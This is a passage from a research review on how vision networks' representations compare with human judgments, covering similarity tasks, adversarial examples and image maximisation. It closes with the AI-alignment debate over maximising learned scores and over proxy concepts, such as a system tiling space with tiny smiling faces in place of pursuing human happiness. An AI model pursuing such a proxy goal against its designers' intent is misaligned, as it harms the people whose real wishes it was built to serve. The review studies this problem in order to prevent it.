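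They also compared networks that differed in only one respect. Neither the architecture nor the number of weights noticeably affected agreement with people, and accuracy on ImageNet was almost unrelated to it (r = .10). The training objective mattered much more. For example, among networks that learn without labels, those trained to separate different pictures agreed with people better than those trained only to treat two versions of one picture alike.

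Training data also mattered, but more of it did not always help. The networks trained on captions used between 400 million and 6.6 billion pictures, yet their scores were within 1.5 percentage points of each other. Networks trained on ecoset, a collection meant to bring networks closer to human perception, did worse than those trained on ImageNet. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspected that closing the gap with human perception would require another kind of training signal.

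### What networks have in common

In *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026) examined which dimensions recur across networks. Their work complicates the idea that networks mostly learn visual patterns, which the visual dominance in VGG-16 might suggest. They calculated similarities between 22,248 THINGS pictures in each of 162 networks and split each network's similarities into 50 non-negative dimensions. They then scored all 8,100 dimensions by how consistently each reappeared in the other networks.

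Online participants labelled 1,059 representative dimensions. They judged 78% of the least widely shared dimensions to be neither visual nor semantic, compared with only 4% of the most widely shared. They judged 80% of the most widely shared to be semantic or mixed. Because THINGS has many pictures of each kind of object, Mahner and colleagues could also calculate, without relying on participants' judgments, how much of a dimension's variance lay between kinds of object rather than between pictures of the same kind. This share was about 78% for the most widely shared tenth of dimensions and 29% for the least widely shared tenth.

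That measure distinguishes a dimension for teapots from one for lighting or viewpoint, but a dimension for fur could score just as well as one for dogs.

Part of the contrast with VGG-16 arises because the 80% includes mixed dimensions. The rest is consistent with the fire engine example. When the researchers removed dimensions one at a time, the widely shared ones contributed no more to a network's overall similarities than the idiosyncratic ones. Networks may therefore learn some of the same conceptual dimensions but give their other dimensions just as much weight. The more widely shared half of each network's dimensions matched 42% of people's odd-one-out choices on average, compared with 37% for the other half.

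Overall correlations can also hide where the agreement lies. A network could get a respectable correlation with people just by placing animals far from vehicles, with everything inside each group in the wrong place. Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, tested for this by removing the objects' names. Their method receives only the distances between objects for people and for a network, and searches for the pairing of objects that best preserves them. It minimises

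Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl

where D_ij is the distance between objects i and j for people, D′_kl is the distance between k and l in the network, and Γ_ik indicates how far the method pairs i with k. If the two structures are the same, dogs should end up paired with dogs.

The best CLIP models paired about 20% of objects correctly, which is far better than chance with so many candidates. The others were closer to some other object's position than to their own, though the test is strict, since an object has to be in the right place relative to all the others at once. Networks trained only on unlabeled images were at chance for individual objects but above chance for broad categories.

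### Retraining on human-like similarities

A linear transformation leaves the network unchanged. Training the network further on the THINGS judgements doesn't work well either, Lampinen and Greff explain, because the judgements cover so few pictures. A large network soon fits those pictures too closely and loses many of its earlier abilities.

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, got around this by using one network to generate training data for others. The work came mainly from Google DeepMind. It has three steps:

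1. Fit a linear transformation to SigLIP, a large network trained on captions, so that its odd-one-out choices match people's. The result is called the teacher.
2. Sort the ImageNet pictures into 500 clusters according to the teacher's activations. Form ten million triplets, typically with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and record how probable the teacher makes each possible answer.
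3. Retrain other networks, called students, to reproduce those probabilities, with a penalty for moving their weights far from the original values.

The first step raised SigLIP's agreement with people on THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%. The study used a ceiling of 66.7%, so SigLIP moved from about a third of the way between guessing and the ceiling to 85% of the way.

Using probabilities lets the students learn which triplets are ambiguous. The penalty for a triplet is Σ p ln(p/q), where p and q are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for each of the three answers. The penalty is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are equal. If the teacher's are .8, .15 and .05 and the student's are .4, .4 and .2, the penalty is .34, even though the student does not clearly favour a wrong answer.

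To test the student networks, the researchers collected new judgements from 473 people, with five people judging each triplet, and named the dataset Levels. A network's score is the share of triplets on which it matches the majority judgement.

| Pictures in the triplet | Original networks | Retrained networks | One person against the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different categories | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
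| One category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

The original networks did worst when all three pictures came from different categories, and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet was barely above chance. The same kinds of network were good at detecting when two pictures shared a category, which their training had rewarded. Their training had not required them to represent a dog as more similar to a fish than to a sofa.

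Some retrained networks scored higher than people did on a test of agreement with people. This was possible because the networks' target was the majority answer, which individual people often don't give. A network that always gave the majority answer would score 100%.

The students also became uncertain about the triplets that people found difficult. For triplets from three different categories, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most .18 to about .5.

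Before retraining, the vision transformer placed pictures of lizards close to those of some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. Afterwards, it placed them close to other animals. This is useful when a network has to learn "animal" from a single picture of a lizard. When the networks were given one labelled picture per class, retraining improved accuracy in 32 of 40 comparisons over ten datasets. It also helped when the test pictures came from different subgroups than the training pictures, and it raised accuracy by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify.

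These gains are the best reason to think that human-like similarity is more than a matter of taste, because the robustness tests have correct answers that don't depend on opinions about similarity. Some of the benefit may come from the teacher, which was larger than most of the students and was trained on captions. But students from the same SigLIP family as the teacher also improved, so caption training can't explain all of it.

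The retraining rewards a network for making the same choices as people, but a network can do that using different dimensions, as VGG-16 did. Repeating Mahner's comparison on a retrained network would show whether its "animal" dimension still includes cages.

### Context and instructions

All of these methods give each picture one fixed position, so each pair has one fixed similarity. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) traces the objection to this idea to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who argued in 1972 that things can be alike in many ways and that similarity has no single definition. In 1977 the psychologist Amos Tversky rejected theories that treat similarity as distance, because people's judgements depend on context and are asymmetric. People may judge A to be more similar to B than B is to A.

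The dot product of x and y is the same in either order, so it can't represent x being more similar to y than y is to x. The odd-one-out task can't reveal this asymmetry either, because its comparisons are symmetric.

Context is easier to account for. In 1986 Robert Nosofsky showed that distances can predict people's judgements very well if each context has its own weights for the dimensions. In the earlier example, a picture of a frog might reduce the weight on "red" and make the fire engine the odd one out, while a picture of a tomato might do the opposite.

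Born and colleagues built a version of this for networks. A small added network turns the context picture c into a matrix A_c, and the similarity of x and y becomes

s(x, y | c) = xᵀ A_c y

One example triplet consists of a dog, a canoe and a horse pulling a cart. Without context, the model picks the dog as the odd one out, presumably because it groups the cart and the canoe as vehicles. With a deer as context, similarities between animals count for more, and the model picks the canoe, which matches the human choice.

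They trained this on about a million judgements and compared it with the original networks and a fixed transformation. "Retrained" refers to the networks from the Google DeepMind work.

| Network | Unchanged | Fixed transformation | With context |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% |
| DINOv2, retrained | 57.7% | 59.8% | 68.7% |
| SigLIP | 47.1% | 58.2% | 68.2% |
| SigLIP, retrained | 57.1% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
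| Vision transformer, trained on labels | 38.6% | 46.0% | 53.9% |
| Vision transformer, retrained | 57.9% | 58.5% | 67.2% |

Adding context raised the fixed transformation's score by 7 to 10 percentage points in every case. The table also gives some evidence on whether networks lack features or just give them the wrong weights. For SigLIP, a fixed transformation scored slightly higher than retraining. For the vision transformer trained on labels, it scored much lower, at 46.0% compared with 57.9% for retraining. That network may have lacked some of the features it needed, although the penalty that kept the transformation close to the original may also have lowered the score.

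The gain from context is hard to interpret because nobody in the experiment judged these triplets. People saw a central picture surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to it. Born and colleagues turned each response into triplets containing the two chosen pictures and one unchosen picture, which they counted as the odd one out. A network with fixed similarities could do well on this by selecting whichever picture was least like the central one. None of the three versions in the table uses that strategy, so the comparison doesn't show that the context changed how similar the other pictures seemed to one another. Born and colleagues acknowledge that pairing the two chosen pictures is an assumption the original task did not require.

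Instructions may also affect which images people judge to be similar. Mahner and colleagues, who studied VGG-16, call for further work on how instructions affect agreement between people and networks. Someone told to judge only by colour would surely choose differently from someone told to judge by use. For Levels, Muttenthaler and colleagues told participants they could go by either semantic or perceptual features, which left the balance to each person. The THINGS dimensions are best understood as the weights people use for this particular task, averaged over many third pictures.

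### Models that give ratings

Vision-language models can answer a question about similarity directly, so researchers don't have to choose a layer and a formula, but the answers don't necessarily match people's. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google has since replaced, on the Levels triplets. The models did about as well as the better of the original vision networks, or slightly better, but substantially worse than the retrained ones.

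Vision-language models can do very well on purely visual comparisons. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) had several models rate the visual similarity of every pair among 360 photographs of rocks (64,620 pairs) on a scale from 1 to 9. The researchers then placed the rocks in an eight-dimensional space so that similar rocks were close together, rotated and stretched this space to fit one based on human ratings, and compared the two.

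With eight dimensions, GPT-4o's correlation with people was .93 for lightness, .86 for grain size and .91 for shininess, but only .32 for whether a rock was reddish or greenish. When Sanders and colleagues allowed ten dimensions, the last figure rose to .80. The model's ratings had already contained information about hue, but hue influenced them too little to get its own dimension at first. Changing the instructions to encourage ratings in the middle of the scale altered the numbers but hardly their order, and ratings under the old and new instructions had a correlation of .92.

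They also used the spaces to predict which rocks people would confuse when learning to sort them into ten types. The spaces from GPT-4o and Llama 4 predicted this better than the one based on people's similarity ratings. But the human space was noisy because most pairs had only one or two human ratings, while the models had rated every pair. The result therefore doesn't mean that the models perceive rocks in a more human way than people do.

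Bare geometric shapes are a special case because the geometry is itself the concept. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* (Pajot, Morfoisse and colleagues, 2026) used data from people who had looked for the outlier among quadrilaterals ranging from squares to irregular shapes. The faster and more accurately people found an outlier, the more different it must have seemed from the other shapes. Squares and rectangles seemed similar to each other and very different from irregular shapes.

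An earlier theory holds that people encode such shapes with symbols, as lists of properties like right angles and parallel sides. Similarities based on these lists correlated with people's at .68. Networks trained on ImageNet did worse, but the best networks, including versions of CLIP and DINOv3, came close to .9. The size of the training set was by far the best predictor of a network's score, and the number of weights had no measurable effect. Pajot and colleagues picked the layer of each network that agreed best with people, which raises all the networks' scores somewhat.

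The list of properties no longer improved the statistical model's predictions once the model included DINOv3's similarities. Pajot and colleagues suggest that the best networks capture both the geometric properties and simpler visual ones. But a high correlation over eleven shapes doesn't establish that DINOv3 has a feature for right angles. Researchers could look for a direction that represents right angles and test whether it also responds to them in shapes with more than four sides.

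Another of their experiments used pictures of the same things in three formats: photographs, line drawings and simple compositions, such as a fish made of an ellipse and a triangle. Such a composition keeps almost none of a real fish's texture or detail. The networks matched these pictures well across formats, but not as well as people did.

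## What happens when a learned feature is maximised

Classification and similarity tests use existing pictures. A search for the picture that maximises a feature can instead end at an arrangement of pixels that no camera would record. Feature visualisation is a search of this kind, and it often misleads people about what a unit does on photographs. More generally, a feature can separate photographs of dogs from other photographs almost perfectly and still give its highest score to something that isn't a dog.

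### How invisible changes add up

The simplest case is a linear score. Let x be the list of a picture's n pixel values, each between 0 and 1, and let w be a list of weights. The score is w·x, the sum of each value times its weight. Suppose someone may change every value by at most ε. The way to raise the score most is to add ε wherever the weight is positive and subtract ε wherever it is negative. Each value then contributes an extra ε|w_i|. If m is the average size of a weight, the score rises by

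ε Σ|w_i| = εmn

This derivation comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If m is .01 and ε is 1/255, which is one step on the scale that image files normally use, the rise is

150,528 × .01 / 255 ≈ 5.9

Nobody could see any of these changes on its own. But if the score is the logarithm of the odds that the picture shows a dog, raising it from −3 to 2.9 raises the probability of "dog" from 5% to 95%.

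Random changes of the same size barely change the score, because they mostly cancel. If every weight has size .01 and each value moves up or down by 1/255 at random, the score typically moves by only about .015, since the typical change grows with the square root of n rather than with n. Noisy photographs in a test set therefore don't reveal the problem.

Without the limit on ε, the highest-scoring picture has a 1 wherever the weight is positive and a 0 wherever it is negative, so it is a map of the weights' signs. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it made errors on only 1.6% of ordinary digits. A person would see no connection between its map and 3s or 7s. Yet shifting each pixel by a quarter of its range according to this map raised the error rate to 99%, even though the digits remained easy to read. Training had fixed how the classifier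 scored digits but had done nothing to lower the score of a pattern that no digit resembles.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that they are close enough to linear for the same argument to apply. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this. Networks built from the most common kind of unit are exactly linear within small regions of the space of images, and the paper found that the path from a photograph to its adversarial version crosses many of these regions. Small effects can still add up if the slope stays similar from one region to the next, but εmn no longer reliably predicts the total effect, and linearity can't fully explain adversarial examples.

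### Static that scores higher than a photograph

Searches on deep networks with no limit on changes to the image produced pictures that people couldn't recognise. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) describes such images that networks assigned to familiar classes with 99.99% confidence, including white-noise static labelled "lion".

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure how much of the space of images a class takes up. They started from random static, adjusted the pixels until the network gave the chosen class a probability above .9, and repeated this from fresh static many times. Then they estimated how many dimensions the resulting images vary in. One of their measures is the participation ratio,

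(Σ λ_j)² / Σ λ_j²

where λ_j is the variance of the images along the j-th of a set of perpendicular directions. Equal variance in ten directions and none in the rest gives 10²/10, or 10. For a standard ResNet-50, the images for a class varied in over 130,000 of the 150,528 possible dimensions. Photographs of a single class vary in about 20.

CLIP did no better. It usually gives a photograph a similarity of about 0.3 with a simple matching caption, and gives static about 0.25. The search found pictures with a similarity of at least 0.6 to "a photo of a bedroom", and they too looked like static. Replacing the caption with a string of random letters gave just as many dimensions.

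The dimension counts partly reflect where the searches started. Each search begins from new static and stops once it passes the threshold, so the final image keeps much of that static. The result is still remarkable, because it means that a small change to almost any static is enough to make the network confident of almost any class.

### Predictive patterns that people don't use

One might conclude that the sensitivity is just a defect, an accident of training with no basis in the pictures. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that much of it comes from patterns that really do predict the label. Let y be 1 for pictures in a class and −1 for the others. A feature f, scaled to average zero, is useful if

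E[y f(x)] > 0

where E is the average over pictures. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even when an adversary makes the worst permitted change δ to each picture:

E[min over δ of y f(x + δ)] > 0

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favour a dog's ears over a faint pattern that predicts "dog" equally well.

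To test this, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. They altered each training picture imperceptibly until a trained network assigned it to some other class, then changed its label to that class. To a person, every new label looks wrong. They trained a new network on the altered pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels. It classified 63.3% correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained normally and 10% for guessing.

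In a harder version, the new label depended on the old one, so every dog might be labelled "cat". A network that learned from the visible animals would then call real dogs cats. Accuracy was still 43.7%, so the new network must have learned something from the imperceptible alterations that also holds for unaltered photographs.

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts how several research groups, some of them sceptical, examined the result and ended up replicating and extending it. Its implications for the patterns are less clear. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that the patterns become largely useless to networks that learn without labels, while robust features remain as useful as natural ones. The paper concludes that the patterns are shortcuts specific to one way of training.

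Both findings can be true. A pattern can predict a dataset's labels without having the many other uses of a person's concept of a dog. Ilyas and colleagues also never claimed to explain every adversarial example. They mention a construction by Preetum Nakkiran that fools networks without using predictive patterns, and a network trained on his examples learns nothing useful.

### Why robust training changes the picture

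Adversarial training makes a network robust by searching, at each step, for the permitted alteration to a picture that most damages the network's answer, then training on the altered picture. When Goodfellow and colleagues used it on a network for handwritten digits, the error rate on adversarial digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size hardly helped. The weights of the adversarially trained network were also more localised and easier to interpret.

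The linear case shows why. The worst alteration lowers the score by ε|w_i| at each pixel, so a weight is worth keeping only if the classes differ at that pixel by enough to offset the loss. Thousands of small weights on barely informative pixels are no longer worth keeping.

Ilyas and colleagues worked out a case with bell-shaped distributions, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose a picture has two properties, A and B. For dogs, A averages 1 and B averages .1, while for other things they average −1 and −.1. The variance is 1 for A and .01 for B. Both properties are equally good evidence, since each average is one standard deviation from zero. The most accurate classifier weights each property by its average divided by its variance, which gives 1 for A and 10 for B. A search that can make only a small change will therefore change B, even though dogs differ from other things ten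 times more in A.

Robust training works roughly as if it added the same extra variance to every property. If the extra variance is 1, the weights become 1/2 = .5 for A and .1/1.01 ≈ .1 for B. The search now mainly changes A, which is where a person would look for the difference.

*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) gives a related reason. Earlier research had shown that one can alter a standard classifier's gradients, which the search uses to change each pixel, almost at will without affecting the classifier's accuracy. The gradients therefore need not point towards anything a person would recognise. Adversarial training removes this freedom because the gradients determine the image changes that the network must withstand.

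Gorton and Lewis (2025) offer an alternative account in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They argue that superposition lets an attacker activate the target by slightly activating many unrelated features that each overlap a little with it. In the earlier example of a car stored among 25 dog units, raising each dog unit by only .2 would register as a car. In toy networks with 100 features and 20 units, more superposition made the networks more vulnerable, except for a dip where features paired up in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

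In ResNet18, a real network, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether more robust versions had less superposition, not whether reducing superposition made the network more robust. SAEs reconstructed the activations of more robust versions more accurately, which suggests that these versions had less superposition. But that doesn't show that superposition causes the vulnerability, since discarding brittle features would reduce both superposition and vulnerability.

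Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, found such discarding in the same kind of toy network. He made 30 features strong and 70 weak, and adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak ones. The accounts of Ilyas and of Gorton and Lewis may therefore describe the same change. But his setup made this result easy to get, because the weak features were 30 times smaller than the strong ones. With a loss based on squared errors, dropping a weak feature increases the loss about 900 times less than dropping a strong one.

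Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks and found that more robust ones had classes with fewer dimensions. In the most robust networks, maximising a few of the classes gave images that people could recognise. One network produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer, from classes with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. A moderately robust network, whose classes had ratios from about 1,400 to 3,000, produced nothing recognisable. On ImageNet, robust networks began to produce visible textures and parts of objects. Robust training therefore helps, as the theory predicts, but a search that starts from static with no other restriction still rarely produces a recognisable object.

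### Three ways to get an image from a network

Much of the disagreement about maximisation arises because people confuse procedures that give very different results. Let s(x) be a network's score for how well picture x fits a class. Let G be a generator, a separate network that has learned from real pictures to turn a list of random numbers z into a picture.

| Procedure | What it does | Usual result |
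|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained maximisation | Finds the x with the highest s(x) among all arrays of pixels | Static, or with a very robust network sometimes an exaggerated object |
| Maximisation within a generator's images | Finds the z with the highest s(G(z)) | Something like an object, though people may disagree with the score about what it is |
| Sampling | Draws z at random and returns G(z) | A fairly ordinary picture |

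Sampling doesn't maximise a score. Training a generative adversarial network (GAN) does involve a scorer, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish real pictures from generated ones while the generator learns to produce pictures that the discriminator classifies as real. But both keep changing during training, and the finished generator runs without the discriminator.

The search can also be restricted without a full generator. *Probing the Probes* (2025) maximised directions for concepts such as "boat" and "horse", applying random transformations between steps, and the resulting images showed exaggerated features of those objects. The images also revealed proxies, since directions fitted to whole photographs produced more water around boats and more grass around horses than directions fitted only to the object's region.

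*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) produced a wide range of pictures without a trained generator by optimising against three CLIP models at once. It also used extra captions to reward a polished, rendered look and penalise written text, so some of the pictures' quality comes from people's choices. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) reports recognisable images for many concepts, but not reliably. It warns that the restrictions may sometimes be too tight and hide a real match between the network's concept and ours.

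A good generator keeps the search away from static, but it doesn't make the score right. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, showed this with four of the best adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. They took the classifiers in pairs and searched the images of BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet, for ones on which the pair disagreed. One classifier had to be confident of class A, say a lion, and the other of class B, say a race car. The search maximised

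log p₁(A | x) + log p₂(B | x)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities from the two classifiers. Reznik and colleagues also capped the length of z at 11.5, just above the average of about 11.3 for random z, so that the search couldn't wander far from what BigGAN normally draws.

All 1,008 images contained something like an object. Sixty people chose between the two classes, with ten judging each image. A person's choice matched the majority of the other nine 85 to 87% of the time. The classifiers matched people's choices 49 to 51% of the time, and did no better on images where all ten people agreed.

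The results look like pure guessing partly because of the design. The two classifiers in a pair always disagree, so each human answer matches exactly one of them, and the four results have to average 50%. But no classifier stood out, whereas in a simulation where people judged the way one of the classifiers did, that classifier matched them about 86% of the time.

Seventeen other robust classifiers, which were not used in the search, matched people's choices on the same images 61 to 73% of the time, well below the human level but clearly better than chance. Much of the disagreement is therefore specific to the classifiers used in the search. Optimising a score finds its mistakes, and another score of similar quality will often not share them.

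This is compatible with the evidence that robust networks have something in common with human vision. Reznik and colleagues cite several experiments in which optimising images on robust networks changed how people classified them or how neurons in monkeys responded to them. A network can respond to many of the same properties as people do and still differ from them on which images count as lions.

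### The most face-like image

These procedures were central to a 2022 argument about whether AI systems could learn human values. In a 2009 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that value is fragile, because leaving out one component could ruin everything. A future designed without regard for boredom, for instance, might repeat one excellent moment forever. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replied that one could equally call human faces fragile, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a face.

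But Grace pointed out that machine learning systems don't make that kind of mistake. A person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose. A system that learns from many examples makes small errors throughout instead. Grace showed eight unselected pictures from a website of computer-generated faces, and all of them had noses. She could remember only one bad failure, a face made of neon green goo. She saw no reason to think that small errors in values would be catastrophic.

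Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered that he would be impressed when the maximally face-like image looked human. He argued that an AI system pursuing a goal looks for the highest-scoring outcome, which tests a learned concept much more harshly than producing typical examples does.

Critics replied that nobody uses face generators that way, and that more computing power in training makes a generator's faces more realistic, not more extreme. One critic took "most face-like" to mean the generator's most probable output, set all its random inputs to zero, and got a normal face. Another argued that a planning system could work like an image generator, by sampling realistic plans that fit a goal. The worry would then be a realistic picture of the wrong thing, such as a corpse in place of a happy person, rather than a grotesque face.

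The AI forecaster Ege Erdil thought this missed the point. People avoid maximising the score for faces because they know it would fail, and the example is meant to illustrate that failure. He saw the danger in connecting a powerful optimiser to a scorer that is accurate only on familiar inputs. He also thought faces were too easy a test, because if one generated face in a million is hideous, someone deletes it, whereas a single bad decision by a powerful system might be irreversible. Ronny Fernandez, who found Grace's section on values her strongest, agreed with him that people can judge a picture of a face almost perfectly but can't judge every plan that well.

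Both sides are largely right on the facts. Grace was right that generators learn what faces look like without leaving out anything important, and her critics were right that a typical sample is an ordinary face. Soares was right about maximisation for standard classifiers, which give their highest scores to static, though his challenge is less difficult to meet with the most robust networks. The BigGAN experiment supports Erdil, because even a search confined to plausible images found the targeted classifiers' errors.

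A system may have a concept even if its scorer fails under maximisation. The macaque face neurons failed the same kind of test, although macaques recognise faces well.

The remaining dispute is about how future systems will choose their actions. The face generator is a fair comparison if they sample from plans like those they learned from, but the maximised classifier is a better one if they search for whatever scores highest. Erdil objected that a system that only imitates human plans can't do much better than the people it imitates. One of the critics answered that such a system could also learn from plans it had tried in a simulated world, and that its scorer could keep improving alongside it.

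Many systems will probably combine the two, and then the balance matters. One standard compromise maximises the average score minus β times a measure of how far the system's outputs have moved from the generator's distribution p(x). The best solution gives each picture a probability proportional to

p(x) · exp(s(x)/β)

Suppose bizarre pictures make up a trillionth of a generator's output, and each scores 20 points higher than an ordinary face. When β is 1, about one picture in 2,000 is bizarre, but when β is 0.5, bizarre pictures outnumber ordinary faces by more than 200,000 to one.

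## Proxy concepts and the alignment of AI systems

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building machines that learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and using what they learned as the goal for more capable machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Magical Categories* describes how this could go wrong. If the training examples are pictures of people smiling and people frowning, "happy person" and "smile-shaped thing" both fit them perfectly. A powerful machine that had learned the second concept might fill space with microscopic pictures of smiling faces.

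Hibbard replied that a machine capable of this would recognise happiness better than people do, so tiny pictures wouldn't fool it. But the machine could distinguish the pictures from people and still pursue the smile shape, if training had made that feature its goal. "Smile-shaped thing" would then be a proxy concept, one that coincides with the intended concept on the training data and departs from it elsewhere.

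Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with a story whose source he had never managed to find. An army trains a network to tell photographs of woods with hidden tanks from photographs of empty woods. The network does well at first but fails on new photographs, because all the tank pictures had been taken on cloudy days and it had learned to recognise the weather. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an investigation by the writer Gwern Branwen, concludes that this probably never happened. Details vary between versions. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky blamed a difference in how two rolls of film had been developed, and *Detecting Tanks* quotes a 1992 version in which the story is already called a legend.

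### Classifiers that rely on backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) tested how much image classifiers rely on backgrounds. They cut objects out of ImageNet pictures in nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and fish, and pasted them onto new backgrounds. A ResNet-50 classified 82.3% of them correctly when the background came from another picture of the same class, and 76.3% when it came from a random class. Across five networks, this gap ranged from 6 to 14 percentage points. Other networks, trained only on backgrounds, classified 40 to 50% of normal pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing.

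The average gap understates the problem. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made a network choose the background's class. As with the BigGAN images in the previous section, searching for failures turned up far more than one would expect from random sampling.

Background can be a useful cue, since fish are usually in water, and people use context too. Xiao and colleagues found that more accurate networks got more information from backgrounds and were also less affected when backgrounds changed. Accuracy alone can't show which cue a network used. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reports that CLIP correctly identified a water ouzel, a bird that lives by streams, by relying on the water around it, but mistook a jaguar for a cheetah while relying on the animal itself.

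*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) concludes that neither larger scale nor training without labels solves the problem of models relying on proxies. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's movements.) In one example, a dataset contains few blond men, so a hair colour classifier learns to use a person's sex as a cue.

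The standard test for such cues is Waterbirds, a set of pictures of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto water or land. Researchers report the worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, used a version in which every waterbird in the training set was on water and every landbird on land. A simple classifier trained on CLIP's output had a worst-group accuracy of 24.5%. That is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the classifier often followed the background instead of the bird.

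Zaazou and Thomas largely fixed this by treating CLIP's vector for a scene as the sum of an object part v and a background part u. They pasted each object onto K random backgrounds and averaged the results:

a ≈ v + (1/K) Σ u_k

With enough backgrounds, the second term is nearly the same for every object, so it can't help tell objects apart. After the network was retrained to produce *a* whenever it saw the same object on a new background, worst-group accuracy rose to 91.8%, compared with 71.4% for ordinary training with labels on the same pictures.

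Their evidence that scenes are sums is weaker than this result. They measured the cosine between a scene's vector and the sum of the vectors for its object and its background, and got .82 for CLIP. But a network that ignored the background would score .71 if the object and background vectors were at right angles, and more if they were similar, as CLIP's vectors tend to be. The method also works only for cues that someone can cut away from the object, so it can't be applied to the example of sex and hair colour.

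### Learning several concepts and asking which was meant

Zaazou and Thomas knew in advance that the background was the misleading cue. Aligned AI, a company in Oxford, wanted systems that would find the possible meanings themselves and ask a person to choose. The company's *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* introduces HappyFaces, a test that resembles Yudkowsky's example. The labelled pictures show smiling faces with "HAPPY" written on them and unsmiling faces with "SAD". Some of the unlabelled pictures combine a smile with "SAD" or an unsmiling face with "HAPPY".

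The labels fit both recognising expressions and reading words, and the trainer could want either. A program therefore has to produce a classifier for each task. A person can then choose between them by labelling a single picture in which the face and the word conflict.

The test is harder when fewer of the unlabelled pictures are in conflict. Aligned AI's own method scored 92.5% when 10% of the unlabelled pictures were in conflict. A program that only read the words, and used that answer for both tasks, would score 100% on one and 50% on the other. That averages 75%, so any score up to 75% is unimpressive.

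Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, had already published a method of this kind, called DivDis. Their network has two output parts, or heads, that share the earlier layers. Both heads must label the training pictures correctly, and training also penalises the mutual information between their answers on the unlabelled pictures:

I = Σ p(a, b) ln( p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) )

Here p(a, b) is the share of unlabelled pictures on which one head answers a and the other answers b. The sum is zero when neither head's answer gives any information about the other's. Rewarding disagreement wouldn't achieve the same thing, because both heads could rely on the word and give opposite answers. After training, a person labels the pictures on which the heads disagree most, and DivDis keeps the more accurate head.

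On a version of Waterbirds with the same complete overlap between birds and backgrounds, DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%. A pair of independently trained networks reached 34.8%, probably because both learned the easier cue. With four labels, DivDis did better than two other methods did with 128.

The penalty assumes that the right concepts are independent on the unlabelled pictures. In HappyFaces, they are independent if half of these pictures are in conflict. A word reader and a smile detector then give each of the four combinations of answers a quarter of the time, and I is 0. If only 10% are in conflict, the shares are .45, .45, .05 and .05, and I is .37. The penalty then pushes the heads away from the two concepts a person would want.

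Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) confirmed this weakness in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*. They compared DivDis with a method that rewards disagreement on every unlabelled picture. DivDis worked best when half the pictures were in conflict, and the other method worked best when all were. Under other conditions, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. Using more than two heads did not meaningfully improve results. Replacing the best combination of architecture and earlier training with the second best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. These methods therefore seem to depend on the network already tending to form the right concept.

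In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) name the general problem. Concept extrapolation is the ability to take a concept, feature or goal defined in one context and extend it safely to a more general one. HappyFaces tests only a small part of this, because the conflicting pictures are available during training. A system whose own actions could create a new kind of conflict would need to notice it beforehand. Aligned AI eventually aims to develop a method that can do this from a single picture, or even from one that the system only predicts.

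### The natural abstraction hypothesis

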